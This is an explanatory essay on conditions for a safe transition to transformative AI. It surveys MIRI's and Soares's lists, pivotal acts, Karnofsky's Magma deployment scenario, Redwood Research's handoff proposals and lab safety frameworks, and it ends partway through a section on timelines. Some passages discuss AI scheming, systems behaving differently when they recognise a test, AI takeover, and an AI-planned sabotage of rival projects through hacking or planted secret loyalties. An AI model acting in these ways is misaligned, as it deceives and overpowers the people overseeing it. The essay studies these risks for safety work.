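# Conditions for a safe transition to transformative AI: deployment strategy, time, governance and integrated alignment work

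## The list of conditions and where it comes from

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some AI safety researchers expect its arrival to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction, unless many conditions are met first, and a few have listed those conditions. Nate Soares (2022) gives one of the fuller lists in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI had discussed some of the same topics in 2017, reasoning backwards from a good future to what people would have to do in the present.

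### Terms

The definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* (2023), the term concerns AI's effects on things such as the economy and state power, whereas AGI and superintelligence describe what a system can do. Open Philanthropy later found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution". The definition compares AI's effects to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is a much higher bar than a new wave of business technology.

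Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can, but usage varies a lot. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes weak AGI, which performs general tasks at about the level of an average person, from full AGI, which does roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own at expert level or better. In the discussion under Soares's post, his colleague Rob Bensinger defined "early" AGI as whatever people build within five years of first starting on a system that could do all the work of human engineers in at least one hard science.

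Superintelligence is a higher level of capability. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the word for AI that is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. An aligned system can still do great harm if the people directing it want harm. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable models of its day. Deployment means putting a trained system to work where it can affect the world outside the developer's own tests. In MIRI's writing, the word usually refers more narrowly to the moment when a developer puts into operation a system powerful enough to determine what happens to everyone.

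### MIRI's chain of 2017

*MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2017), an appeal to donors, includes a short passage headed "Strategic background". In it, MIRI started from a desired outcome, asked how it would most likely come about, and repeated the question until the answer was something people could do at the time.

The list starts from the goal of a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought that nobody could yet say much with confidence about what such a future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one conception of it would probably get both the conception and its execution badly wrong. So humanity first needs a stable period in which decision-makers can improve their judgment and learn what they don't yet know. MIRI left the full problem of aligning completely autonomous AGI to this period, so the first systems do not have to be trustworthy enough to be given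 the whole future.

A stable period can only begin once the acute risk period has ended. MIRI defined the acute risk period as the decades in which AGI carries a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. People facing that danger have to act under time pressure, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions about the long-term future to go very badly if people rushed them. It therefore proposed dealing with the acute danger first and thinking about the long-term future afterwards.

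Ending the acute risk period requires a technology that reduces the risk. MIRI said there were several plausible candidates but did not name them. It expected someone to get one soon enough with the help of AGI, because it expected AGI to come before any other technology that could do the job. This AGI would be "task-directed", meaning that its developers would use it to automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, just enough to end the danger. Such a decisive use is usually called a pivotal act. MIRI had no firm view on who would build the AGI, and thought it could be anyone from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration.

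This requires what MIRI called a minimal aligned AGI, which in turn has two requirements. First, an "operationally adequate" project must have a technological edge, with enough of a lead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. Such a project has tight security, trustworthy command and a heavy emphasis on alignment, and MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its criteria. Second, the project's developers must understand how their system works internally. They should be able to explain which problems each part solves and how the parts interact, much as the designers of secure software can give a simple explanation of why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities.

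MIRI argued that developers will have that understanding only if they choose approaches to AGI that allow it, because it expected most approaches to be impossible to align afterwards without delays of several years. MIRI aimed its own research at this last link, steering the field towards designs that people can understand and align.

Some readers mistook the whole chain for MIRI's organisational plan. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger explained that MIRI was not trying to build an AGI, and that the chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things turned out well. The 2017 text also allowed for other routes to a good outcome, which MIRI thought less likely but worth some of the world's effort.

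### What "minimal" means

The same post addressed a worse misreading. At least two people had read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", or had thought that MIRI was recommending a weak system as a substitute for hard work on safety. "Minimal" refers to capability. MIRI wanted developers to make alignment their top priority and over-engineer the system for safety, and also to give it no more ability than the task requires. Each additional capability also has to be aligned, which adds another way for alignment to fail.

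A reader asked Bensinger, roughly, whether a developer could keep a system safe by limiting its capability. In the reader's scenario, the developer works hard on safety, knows that one remaining problem will appear only above a certain level of capability, and runs the system well below that level. Bensinger answered that a developer who has to rely heavily on this with its first AGI is probably in a really bad state. He would want a system that does not search for solutions its developers would reject, and he had little faith in one that searches for them and fails only because it lacks the hardware. He thought a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out a lot smarter than anyone intended.

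*Minimality principle*, a LessWrong reference entry, takes the idea further. If a marginally more powerful AI is marginally more dangerous, the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. "Least dangerous" refers to the thinking the plan requires of the AGI. A plan with few risky-looking physical steps may still require the AGI to search for strategies across every possible domain, which the entry describes as dangerous in itself. Designers should make such searches rare and visible, and allow them only with explicit permission.

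A narrow task may not be easier to specify than everything people value. "Do this one job, with no undesirable side effects" leaves a great deal undefined in its last few words, and a full account of what people value might conceivably have a neater mathematical form. Time pressure is probably a better reason to start with a narrow task. A developer with a year or two before its rivals catch up has little hope of building a system that works out what humanity would want on reflection and then carries it out, and a rushed attempt at that could end worse than a rushed attempt at a narrow task.

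### Soares's list of 2022

After the chain and before the list, Soares had an exchange with Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, about Carlsmith's 2021 report on the risk from power-seeking AI. The report broke catastrophe down into a series of steps, all of which had to occur. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) wanted survival broken down the same way. He gave a small example in which humanity lives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out fairly easy, and researchers have a competent, alignment-conscious culture. The 2022 post is a much longer version of that example, with sixteen items in three groups. Soares says that none of the groups is exhaustive.

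The global group describes the world in which a developer would have to act.

- There is some way of using early AGI that would prevent the world's destruction, and it works with systems no more capable than people could realistically align at that stage.
- At least one leading organisation knows of such a strategy and accepts it.
- At least one leading organisation has time to work out how to build AGI, work out how to build a kind that people can align, build and align the actual system, and put it to use. Soares thinks this very likely means either that only one organisation can build AGI for several years, or that all those able to build it are very cautious and avoid putting much pressure on one another.
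- No government or international body blunders, before or during the development of AGI, in a way that stops the group that would have succeeded.

The technical group concerns alignment research.

- People who see themselves as working on alignment take part in the development of AGI, and their work is a central input into how the developer builds and deploys it.
- These people notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it.
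- They go about the problems in a productive way.
- The problems are of a kind where different people's work adds up, or where few steps have to wait for earlier ones; failing that, the researchers have a lot of time.
- Researchers do much of the work without an actual AGI to study; failing that, the world avoids deploying misaligned AGI until they have finished.

The organisational group concerns what goes on inside the developer.

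- The teams that first have AGI care about alignment in the right way. Soares rules out, for instance, people who think it enough to raise an AGI with kindness.
- The bureaucracy can tell a real alignment solution from a fake one, even when its experts disagree and the social and time pressure is immense.
- People inside the organisation can recognise signs of danger.
- Those people may need a great deal of standing among their colleagues.
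- The team does not split up in a way that carries the technology to other organisations.
- The team does not leak the technology, deliberately or by accident, while developing it.
- The team also keeps its insights to itself before it reaches AGI, because a bigger lead could mean three years to work out alignment at that point instead of six months.

Much of the 2022 list repeats the 2017 chain in more detail, and most of the organisational group describes what an "adequate project" would have to be like. But the chain had no link for governments or for whether the leading developer accepts a workable strategy once someone has thought of one. The 2022 list has no separate item for MIRI's demand that developers understand the inner workings of their system. Soares asks only that researchers see the lethal problems coming, by whatever means.

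The list requires only that governments not get in the way. This follows from both documents' assumption that some project saves the situation by building AGI and using it well. MIRI has since changed its emphasis. In its later statement, *The Problem*, it expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and looks to a sufficiently aggressive policy response to prevent it, which gives governments the main role.

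### What the list takes for granted

Soares calls the list a toy model and names one of its assumptions, that there is an alignment problem and that people have to face it under some time pressure. He allows that the world might escape the problem through whole-brain emulation, if engineers learned to run fast, faithful copies of human brains on computers before anyone built AGI. Very capable minds would then exist without anyone having first aligned an artificial one. He adds that this route has plenty of risks of its own, and he is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of.

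The other assumption, which Soares never states in the post, is that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. A forum member called titotal pointed this out on the day of publication, and also objected to treating "alignment problem" and "existential risk" as the same thing, since an AI could do things nobody wanted without killing everyone. Alex Lintz's *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022), a model loosely inspired by a conversation with Soares, begins by stating the background assumption explicitly: if humanity deploys unaligned AGI, it will almost certainly kill us all, and neither our defences nor luck with its values will save us.

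Bensinger defended the premise in a reply to titotal, mostly by arguing that human intelligence is a low bar. He wrote that evolution never selected brains for science, and that people cannot even multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads in under a second. In the board game Go, a professional last beat the best program one year after a program first beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself for about 72 hours, then surpassed what people had learned about the game in some 2,500 years. Bensinger called this a strong hint, but conceded that it proves nothing about scientific work that depends on physical data. The Go results do make it plausible that machines can come to think far better than people. They are little evidence about whether the early systems will, or whether those systems would win against governments and other AI systems that anticipated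 them.

In his replies to Soares's comments, Carlsmith had already questioned the premise's assumption that "operating in the real world" is a single irrevocable switch. He thought developers would probably release systems into limited settings, see what goes wrong, and take back some of the freedom they gave, so the image of a "big red deploy button" pressed with fingers crossed may be misleading.

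A commenter on Lintz's post, drawing on the views of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, turned the same thought into a weaker premise, that a misaligned system is fatal only if it is able to take over. Weaker misaligned systems may appear earlier without being fatal. Every condition still has to hold by some deadline, but the deadline can move. Weaker AI systems could help with the research or make a takeover harder, and they could also do damage that leaves people less able to respond. This premise particularly loosens Soares's technical item about working without an AGI to study, because researchers can learn from earlier systems if those resemble the dangerous one closely enough. Much of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith is about how close that resemblance is likely to be.

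Soares also leaves out misuse, meaning deliberate harm by the people who control an aligned system. He says he could have added a list of such disasters, but he feels fairly optimistic about how reasonable the relevant people would be in a world that had cleared all the other hurdles. He may be right, but the sixteen items cover only the danger from misaligned AI, so even if they all held, they would not guarantee a safe transition.

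### Conjunctive and disjunctive

The "disjunctive" in Soares's title comes from logic. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, defines the pair. In a conjunctive model a disaster D happens only if all of several conditions hold together:

D = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₖ

where ∧ means "and". D can then be no more likely than the least likely of its conditions. In a disjunctive model any one condition is enough:

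D = C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ … ∨ Cₖ

where ∨ means "or", and D is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

Carlsmith's model of catastrophe is conjunctive, meaning that all six of its conditions must hold, so doubt about any one of them is a reason for hope. It must become feasible to build dangerous systems, there must be strong incentives to build them, and safe versions must be much harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive. The unsafe systems must then do enormous damage, the damage must grow until humanity is disempowered, and the disempowerment must amount to an existential catastrophe.

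Soares argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many conditions to hold at once. If survival S needs every item on his list, then S = A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ A₁₆, and the failure of survival is ¬A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬A₁₆ (¬ means "not"), so any single failure is enough for ruin. He wrote the post because people kept telling him that he seemed to think humanity would somehow hit the narrow target of catastrophe. He thinks ruin fills most of the space of outcomes and survival is the narrow target.

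*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a similar worry about Carlsmith's report. The reviewer suspects that asking how humanity avoids a catastrophe, rather than how it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, lowers estimates of the risk. Carlsmith replied to Soares that an argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, and that the skill lies in finding it. Some claims only look conjunctive because somebody chose to split them up, but the prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, really does have three parts that one should estimate more or less separately.

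Soares's list mixes requirements with alternatives. Three of the items contain an "or" in his own wording: one developer with a long lead or several cautious ones, a lot of time or problems that need little sequential work, and research done before AGI or a world that waits for it. He also says that some items trade off against each other, so that a good enough technical solution might remove the need for good team dynamics or good global coordination, and he grants that the factors "aren't totally disjunctive".

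Lintz makes the trade-off explicit with a points system. Victory takes 100 points across three pillars (technical alignment, safety-conscious deployment decisions, and coordination between developers), and a split of 33, 33 and 34 does as well as 90, 5 and 5. No pillar can be at zero, because even a cheap and easy solution does nothing until the leading developers adopt it. Lintz's example is a foolproof way of reading an AGI's mind: it would bring a lot of technical points, and it would also make the deployment decision nearly trivial, since everyone could see whether the system was aligned. In a model like this a weakness in one place need not be fatal, and "any single failure is enough" is then true only of a complete failure, or of one that nothing else makes up for. (The items also tend to succeed or fail together, as both Soares and Lintz accept.)

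A forum member called RAB also criticized the post's method, writing on 1 August 2022 that it seemed meant more to teach MIRI's view to people unfamiliar with it than to defend that view against informed alternatives. RAB thought it left out ways for things to go well, such as a warning shot (an AI accident short of catastrophe) followed by a huge effort, a later arrival of AGI, or very slow growth in capabilities. Bensinger replied three days later that the post was mainly for people who already knew how pessimistic MIRI was but could not understand why Soares called the risk disjunctive.

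RAB was not quite fair about warning shots. Soares does discuss them, but he dismisses them as wishful thinking because the world had just had a warning shot about pandemics and had responded badly. But Bensinger's reply is about the post's purpose and does not answer the rest of RAB's complaint. Soares offers hardly any evidence in the post that a given condition is necessary or that it is unlikely to hold, apart from the American government's handling of COVID-19 and a remark on how little of the AI field works seriously on alignment. A reader can accept his logic in full and still think that half of the sixteen conditions are optional, or that some of them are already in place.

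## What the first capable system would be used for

The first two conditions on Soares's list concern deployment. There has to be some use of early AGI that prevents the world's destruction, and at least one leading organisation has to know of that use and accept it. Solving alignment doesn't guarantee either condition. After one developer builds an aligned system, its rivals can still build an unsafe one a few months later.

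### The deployment problem

Karnofsky (2022), in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, describes the AI deployment problem as the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI when nobody is sure how safe it is or how close others are to deploying their own. He distinguishes action risk, the chance that the developer's own system turns out misaligned and causes a catastrophe, from inaction risk, the chance that somebody less careful deploys a misaligned system while the developer holds back. More alignment work lowers action risk, but inaction risk grows while that work is being done. He compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which one mine is big enough to endanger all the racers.

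Karnofsky finds the situation nerve-wracking even if a safe system takes only about 10% more effort than an unsafe one, because so many companies and governments might try to build such systems, and any of them could skip the extra effort. A careful developer therefore has to use its system to reduce the danger from everyone else.

Soares adds that this use must not require more capability than people can align. Write C_use for the least capability with which a strategy works, and C_align for the greatest capability that developers can align by the time they need it. The strategy is available only if

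C_use ≤ C_align

A plan that needs an AI to invent new weapons has a high C_use. Using the AI to check software continuously would lower C_use, but it might not remove the danger. Most disputes about deployment strategy are about the values of these two quantities.

### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks C_use is very high. He argued in June 2022 that GPUs, the chips that run AI, are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the strongest developers all agree to hold off, they gain time, but weaker ones keep catching up unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide.

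In a group chat in September 2021, he had described how this might happen. In his scenario, the first developer has a system that becomes more intelligent with more computing power and is safe only as long as nobody gives it too much. Several countries' intelligence services steal the code. Some sensibly decide not to run it, and one gives it to domestic companies. Even if the first three groups don't run it, a fourth does.

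Yudkowsky argues that a weak system would not help. A sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In his view, while only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them has to use it for a pivotal act that prevents this. His usual example is using nanomachines to find and burn every GPU in the world. He does not recommend this. He chose the example because he thinks it requires slightly more power than a real pivotal act would, and because he considers every real candidate too far outside acceptable public discussion to name.

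Yudkowsky says that people have looked for a pivotal act that a weak, harmless system could perform, and that he sees no reason why one should exist. He argues that if ordinary human thinking were enough for the task, people could already do it without AI. Other developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as clever as the people who would try to stop them. The task therefore needs a system that finds solutions its makers could not have found, and such a system is dangerous if anything about its goals is wrong.

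It would also have to succeed without practice runs, since people would notice the first few failed attempts to burn all the GPUs. The system must therefore learn its good behaviour in cheaper, safer settings and keep it in a vastly different one. Yudkowsky would accept a system that does the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he does not think developers are on course to meet even that standard. By his account, then, the pivotal act has a C_use well above anything that people currently know how to align.

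Paul Christiano rejects the idea that aligned systems must take a decisive action to reduce the danger. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that they can reduce it gradually in several ways. They can speed up alignment research. They can demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, which might change what companies and governments do. They can also use up the "free energy" on which a rogue system would otherwise grow, meaning opportunities that nobody has taken yet. For example, a rogue system might grow quickly by breaking into badly protected computers or making easy money, but it would find fewer of these opportunities if well-behaved systems had already fixed the software and taken the profits.

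This depends on capabilities growing fairly smoothly. Christiano expects that before any AI can defeat humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems will have either killed people in more mundane ways or greatly advanced human research. He doubts that a system could hide its abilities until the decisive moment, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and training selects against systems that don't. He also thinks AI able to double the pace of AI research could greatly speed up alignment research. On that view, C_align rises along with capability, and useful work starts long before capability reaches the dangerous threshold.

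Christiano also objects to the power that many of Yudkowsky's examples give an AI company. In these examples, the company acquires overwhelming force and uses it for a rather limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. But it could also use that force to dictate a new world order, and existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over covertly, how strongly governments would respond, and how "toxic" such a plan is. He grants that restricting computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

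The two also disagree about whether people could check an AI's work. Yudkowsky argues that people could not tell whether an AI's proposal for a pivotal act, or for solving alignment, was sound. Christiano replies that in almost every field of research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He may be right about most fields, but alignment is a difficult case because the most important proposals concern how a system will behave in situations nobody can safely create. For those proposals, expert inspection may be the only check available.

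Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky offers much evidence. Christiano warns that he states most of his disagreements without argument, and Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists rests partly on nobody having found one. If their disagreement has a single crux, I think it is whether the danger from a rogue system depends on the state of the world around it.

If a system above some level of intelligence would defeat humanity despite any defences, patching software and publishing alignment methods will not protect anyone, and someone has to stop every careless developer. But if such a system would need vulnerabilities that other AI systems can fix, each fix lowers the risk a little.

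*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a position between the two. It replaces "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the defence takes, but the aligned AI must still be capable enough to serve in such a defence. The review also ties the GPU example to one route to alignment, in which the AI accepts correction and carries out a limited order. It prefers the more ambitious route of having an AI learn what people value. A developer taking that second route might use its first system for something quite different.

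### Magma and the monitoring agency

Karnofsky works through the deployment problem with an invented case. He calls it a nearcast, meaning that he assumes the key events happen in a world much like today's. The AI company Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year by training a system with human feedback on many kinds of task. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. An international AI agency, IAIA, tracks such projects and acts against dangerous ones. IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty, and its main asset is that governments take its recommendations seriously. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA both do their best for humanity and trust each other, which he admits is optimistic.

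In the first phase, Magma has no system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, so it should wait. It works on alignment, protects its models from theft, and looks for deals with other companies that would reduce the pressure to race. It also produces what Karnofsky calls public goods, such as evidence about whether misalignment is a real danger and which methods work against it. It shares some of these only with careful developers, since a description of a dangerous capability can also help people build it. IAIA monitors the companies and spreads good security practices.

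The second phase begins once Magma has a system it can trust. Less careful developers are still a threat, and Karnofsky considers these uses of the system against it:

- **Defence and hardening.** Aligned systems work throughout the economy, where they find and repair security holes and compete for money and allies. A misaligned system of similar ability then has a harder time.
- **Alignment research.** The systems help to align their more capable successors. Magma also gives the methods to its competitors, and the cheaper these are, the more likely a careless developer is to use them.
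- **Threat assessment.** They produce evidence and demonstrations of how an AI could do harm, which might persuade other developers to slow down.
- **Monitoring and deals.** They help governments to find dangerous projects. Two companies could also let their AI systems inspect each other's work and report only signs of danger.
- **Enforcement.** Together with a government or an international body, Magma uses its systems to detect violations of a regulatory agreement and, if necessary, to supply the economic or military means of stopping them.
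- **Advice.** The systems look for better plans, including a proposal for international rules that rivals would find convincing.

Hardening works only if the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful as the unsafe systems that others deploy. As those unsafe systems become more powerful, Magma has to keep improving its own, possibly through many rounds, and each round brings a new alignment problem and a new decision about whether to deploy.

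Karnofsky's principle for that decision is that Magma should deploy when the risk of not deploying is greater than the risk of deploying. The comparison is less simple than it looks, because deploying one system rarely removes the danger from all the others. Take some invented numbers. If Magma waits, rivals cause a catastrophe with a probability of 30%. If it deploys, its own system causes one with a probability of 10%, and otherwise the danger from rivals falls to 25%. The total risk with deployment is then

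1 − (0.90 × 0.75) = 32.5%

and Magma should wait, even though its own system is much safer than its rivals'. If deployment cut the rivals' danger to 10%, the total would be 19% and Magma should go ahead. So a fairly safe system with no good use may be worse than none.

In practice Magma would know none of these numbers well, and its staff would be biased towards thinking that the world is better off if they go first. Karnofsky therefore wants Magma to deploy only when a catastrophe is unlikely, and then to do so urgently. He can imagine a case for running a real risk of deploying a misaligned system because others are about to deploy worse ones, but he thinks this should be a last resort.

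The plan fails if unsafe systems can do damage that even the best safe ones cannot contain. Karnofsky would then have IAIA recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI development, if necessary under threat of military force or cyberattack. Whoever delivers this recommendation needs to know the governments well, because one might decide to deploy the most advanced AI before its rivals do. A worldwide shutdown by force resembles a pivotal act, except that states would carry it out, with whatever legitimacy they have, and only after gradual measures had failed.

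Two analysts who extended the scenario estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI. One put it at 25%, with a range of 10 to 50%, and the other at 56%, with a range of 42 to 78%. These are judgements and should not carry much weight, but neither analyst thought the scenario's world was safe, even though it has a well-meaning leader and a competent monitoring agency, which is already better than one might expect.

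If the careful developers win, the third phase begins, in which the risk that anyone deploys misaligned AI is very low. People can still misuse systems that do what their users want, and some governments may try to use them to seize power.

### Handing the problem to the AI systems

Magma's staff decide how their system is used in every round. In a handoff, they give up this role. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes full deference as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Humans would still decide long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth, and the AI systems would remain open to correction by a group of people or a human-run institution.

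The case for handing safety research and strategy over to AI is that people become too slow. Systems about as good as top human experts might work more than 30 times faster than people do, and a company that insisted on understanding every step would fall behind one that didn't. Redwood Research would hand over to systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate this work, because more capable systems are harder to align and oversee. This keeps C_use fairly low. The first systems would have to be good enough to work out what would end the danger, but they wouldn't have to invent it.

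Waiting for a smarter system gains little. Even if it could do the work 500 times faster than people instead of 20 times, the bottleneck would still be the time people first spend making the handoff safe, which is at least a few months. The first systems can also decide whether to hand over to smarter ones, after doing analysis that would take people a very long time.

#### What must be true of the systems

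The systems must not be scheming (behaving well during training and testing in order to gain power later). Most of *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, though it accounts for a large part of the difficulty.

A system that isn't scheming can still be unfit for the job. It has to pursue people's interests on huge, open-ended tasks whose results nobody can check well, and it needs good judgement in fields that provide little feedback. Most training gives a system no practice at this, since developers reward what they can measure. It also has to stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work, while it reflects on its situation and exchanges ideas with many copies of itself. Redwood Research considers matching the best human experts a reasonable target, but admits that nobody really knows what is sufficient. Those experts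 disagree strongly about what ought to happen. Redwood responds that evidence could settle many of these disputes, and that there would be enough AI labour to pursue several strategies at once.

Developers can build tests of AI systems' judgement and alignment and improve the systems until they do well, but the results mean little if a system behaves differently because it recognises the test. Even if it behaves the same, the results come from tasks that people can check, and developers must extrapolate from them to tasks that people can't.

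The capability requirement could also fail if good judgement in fields with little data requires a system to learn from experience as efficiently as a top expert. An AI with that ability could train on far more experience than anyone gathers in a lifetime, and might become vastly superhuman within a month. Handoff would then become possible only very close to the capability level that everyone hoped to postpone. Redwood Research tentatively thinks that such efficient learning is unnecessary, because AI can make up for slow learning with more data and other advantages, but calls the matter unclear.

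#### The basin of good deference

The first systems need not be perfect if they can build better successors. Redwood Research says that AI systems are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, and to ensure that neither they nor their successors take over or cause a catastrophe. Systems that start inside the basin would improve in these ways over successive generations, while those that start outside would get worse. The concept extends the older idea that a sufficiently corrigible AI, one willing to accept correction, would help people make it more corrigible. Redwood's version also requires each generation to be wiser and better at handling the situation.

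Whether a developer can stay in the basin depends on how much extra work this takes. Redwood Research compares the effort needed to keep a system in the basin at some level of capability with the effort needed to reach that level, and calls the ratio the deference-goodness tax. It could be close to zero if researchers find methods that work at every scale. It could also be 1,000%, meaning that the AI systems put ten times as much effort into staying trustworthy as into getting smarter, and a competitor that skipped this work would soon overtake them. The extra work ultimately uses up lead time, though the systems might gain more of that as they go, for instance by persuading others to slow down.

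Nobody has observed such a basin. Redwood Research feels fairly confident that something like it exists but is more worried that it may be very hard to enter. It guesses that systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a month or so of lead. That guess assumes developers have already ruled out scheming and given the systems trustworthy judgement, and most pessimists expect developers to fail at that stage. Christiano reports that pessimists object by asking why AI would solve alignment if humans don't.

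#### Four ways for it to end

Systems that take over from people still face competitors. An alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by a nonprofit that studies the future of AI, gives four end states in which nobody creates a misaligned superintelligence:

- **The leader shares a solution.** Its systems find a way to align AI at any level of capability and give it to everyone. If it costs little, competitors use it, and the world ends up with many aligned AI systems in different hands.
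- **The leader outruns everyone.** If alignment stays expensive, competitors in a hurry will not pay for it. The leader's systems must then stay ahead through further rounds of improvement in software and later in physical technology, all while bearing a cost that the competitors avoid.
- **Regulation stops the competitors.** The leading company persuades governments either to bar others from building such AI or to make everyone use the expensive methods.
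- **Sabotage stops the competitors.** The leader hacks rival projects or plants secret loyalties in their AI systems. In the extreme case it takes over the world.

The first option is by far the most attractive, but it depends on how much extra work or lost performance alignment requires at high levels of capability, which nobody knows yet. Regulation requires governments to act before a competitor does. Sabotage would be a pivotal act planned by an AI, and Christiano's objection to pivotal acts still applies. A handoff therefore postpones the deployment problem rather than solving it, though this could still be very valuable if the systems that inherit the problem are better at solving it than people are.

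The roadmap is a very rough draft, and its handoff plan is for a responsible company that leads by one to twelve months. According to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan. The AI Futures Project itself recommends the approach in *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Handoff after a short lead is the fallback if governments don't do this. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

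### Do leading developers have such a strategy?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company knows of a workable strategy and accepts it, because a company that had settled on a pivotal act would be unlikely to announce it. They can learn from public documents which parts of the deployment problem the companies have worked on openly.

Google DeepMind set out its technical approach to AGI safety in 2025. To prevent misuse, it wants to identify dangerous capabilities early and keep them away from people who would abuse them. Its first line of defence against misalignment is oversight and training intended to produce an aligned model. The second is monitoring and access controls intended to limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. Developers would combine these measures into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. All these measures reduce the danger from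 the developer's own system, but not the danger from a competitor that ignores them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps each of the company's researchers about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, and the "Critical" threshold if it can fully automate AI research. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In spring 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had comparable thresholds, beginning with a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model reached that first threshold, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it had found and reduced the risks from misaligned goals.

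These are rules about when a company may continue. They don't include a plan for what an aligned automated researcher should do about the rest of the world, a standard for when it may take charge of developing its successors, or a choice among end states like the roadmap's four. In Karnofsky's terms, they address action risk but do little about inaction risk. Both companies allowed for a rival that goes ahead without comparable safeguards, but mainly by reserving the right to lower their own requirements if this would add little to the overall danger. Anthropic added that it would then press the American government to regulate, which is at least a step towards one of the four end states, though it leaves the result to the government.

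The people who have thought most about handoff don't expect companies to carry it out deliberately. The roadmap forecasts that companies will increase capabilities too quickly and, because they want to keep people involved, hand over too late. At some point the staff would be too slow to follow what their systems were doing, and a handoff would have happened without anyone deciding that the systems were fit for it. Redwood Research sees a similar bias. Handing over to AI sounds more frightening than building a slightly smarter AI, so a company may keep building smarter systems while it puts off the handoff, and may even give safety as the reason for the delay.

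A company's attitude to losing its lead is probably a better test of acceptance than anything it publishes. In the roadmap's "self immolation" option, the leading developer stops increasing capabilities, puts everything into safety, lets others overtake it and gives its results to the new leader. This would show governments and competitors that the company takes the danger seriously. It could also achieve nothing if the new leader ignores the results, but executives have an obvious interest in believing it would fail. According to the roadmap, the option is quite unlikely to be politically feasible inside a company because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

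## How much time there is and how much is needed

A developer that hopes to use its first aligned systems to counter the danger from its rivals has to make those systems safe before the rivals catch up. Whether it can depends on three lengths of time that people often confuse. The time until transformative AI is how long the world has to prepare. Lead time is how long the leading developer could pause before a rival caught up. Alignment time is how long that developer needs to make a dangerous system safe enough to use, counted from when it is first able to build one.

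Soares's condition compares the time needed for alignment with the developer's lead over its rivals. He expects alignment to take a long time, and the developer's time runs out as soon as a rival deploys its own AGI, so he asks for either a lead of several years or rivals who hold back.

The date AGI arrives matters less directly than the first developer's lead over its competitors. Even if AGI is thirty years away, two companies could reach it in the same month, and neither would then have much time to spare. But any alignment research finished before then would not have to be done during that lead.

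### When transformative AI might arrive

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads forecasting at the AI Futures Project, gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. He made the estimate in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. The trend he finds most convincing is the growth in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete on their own.

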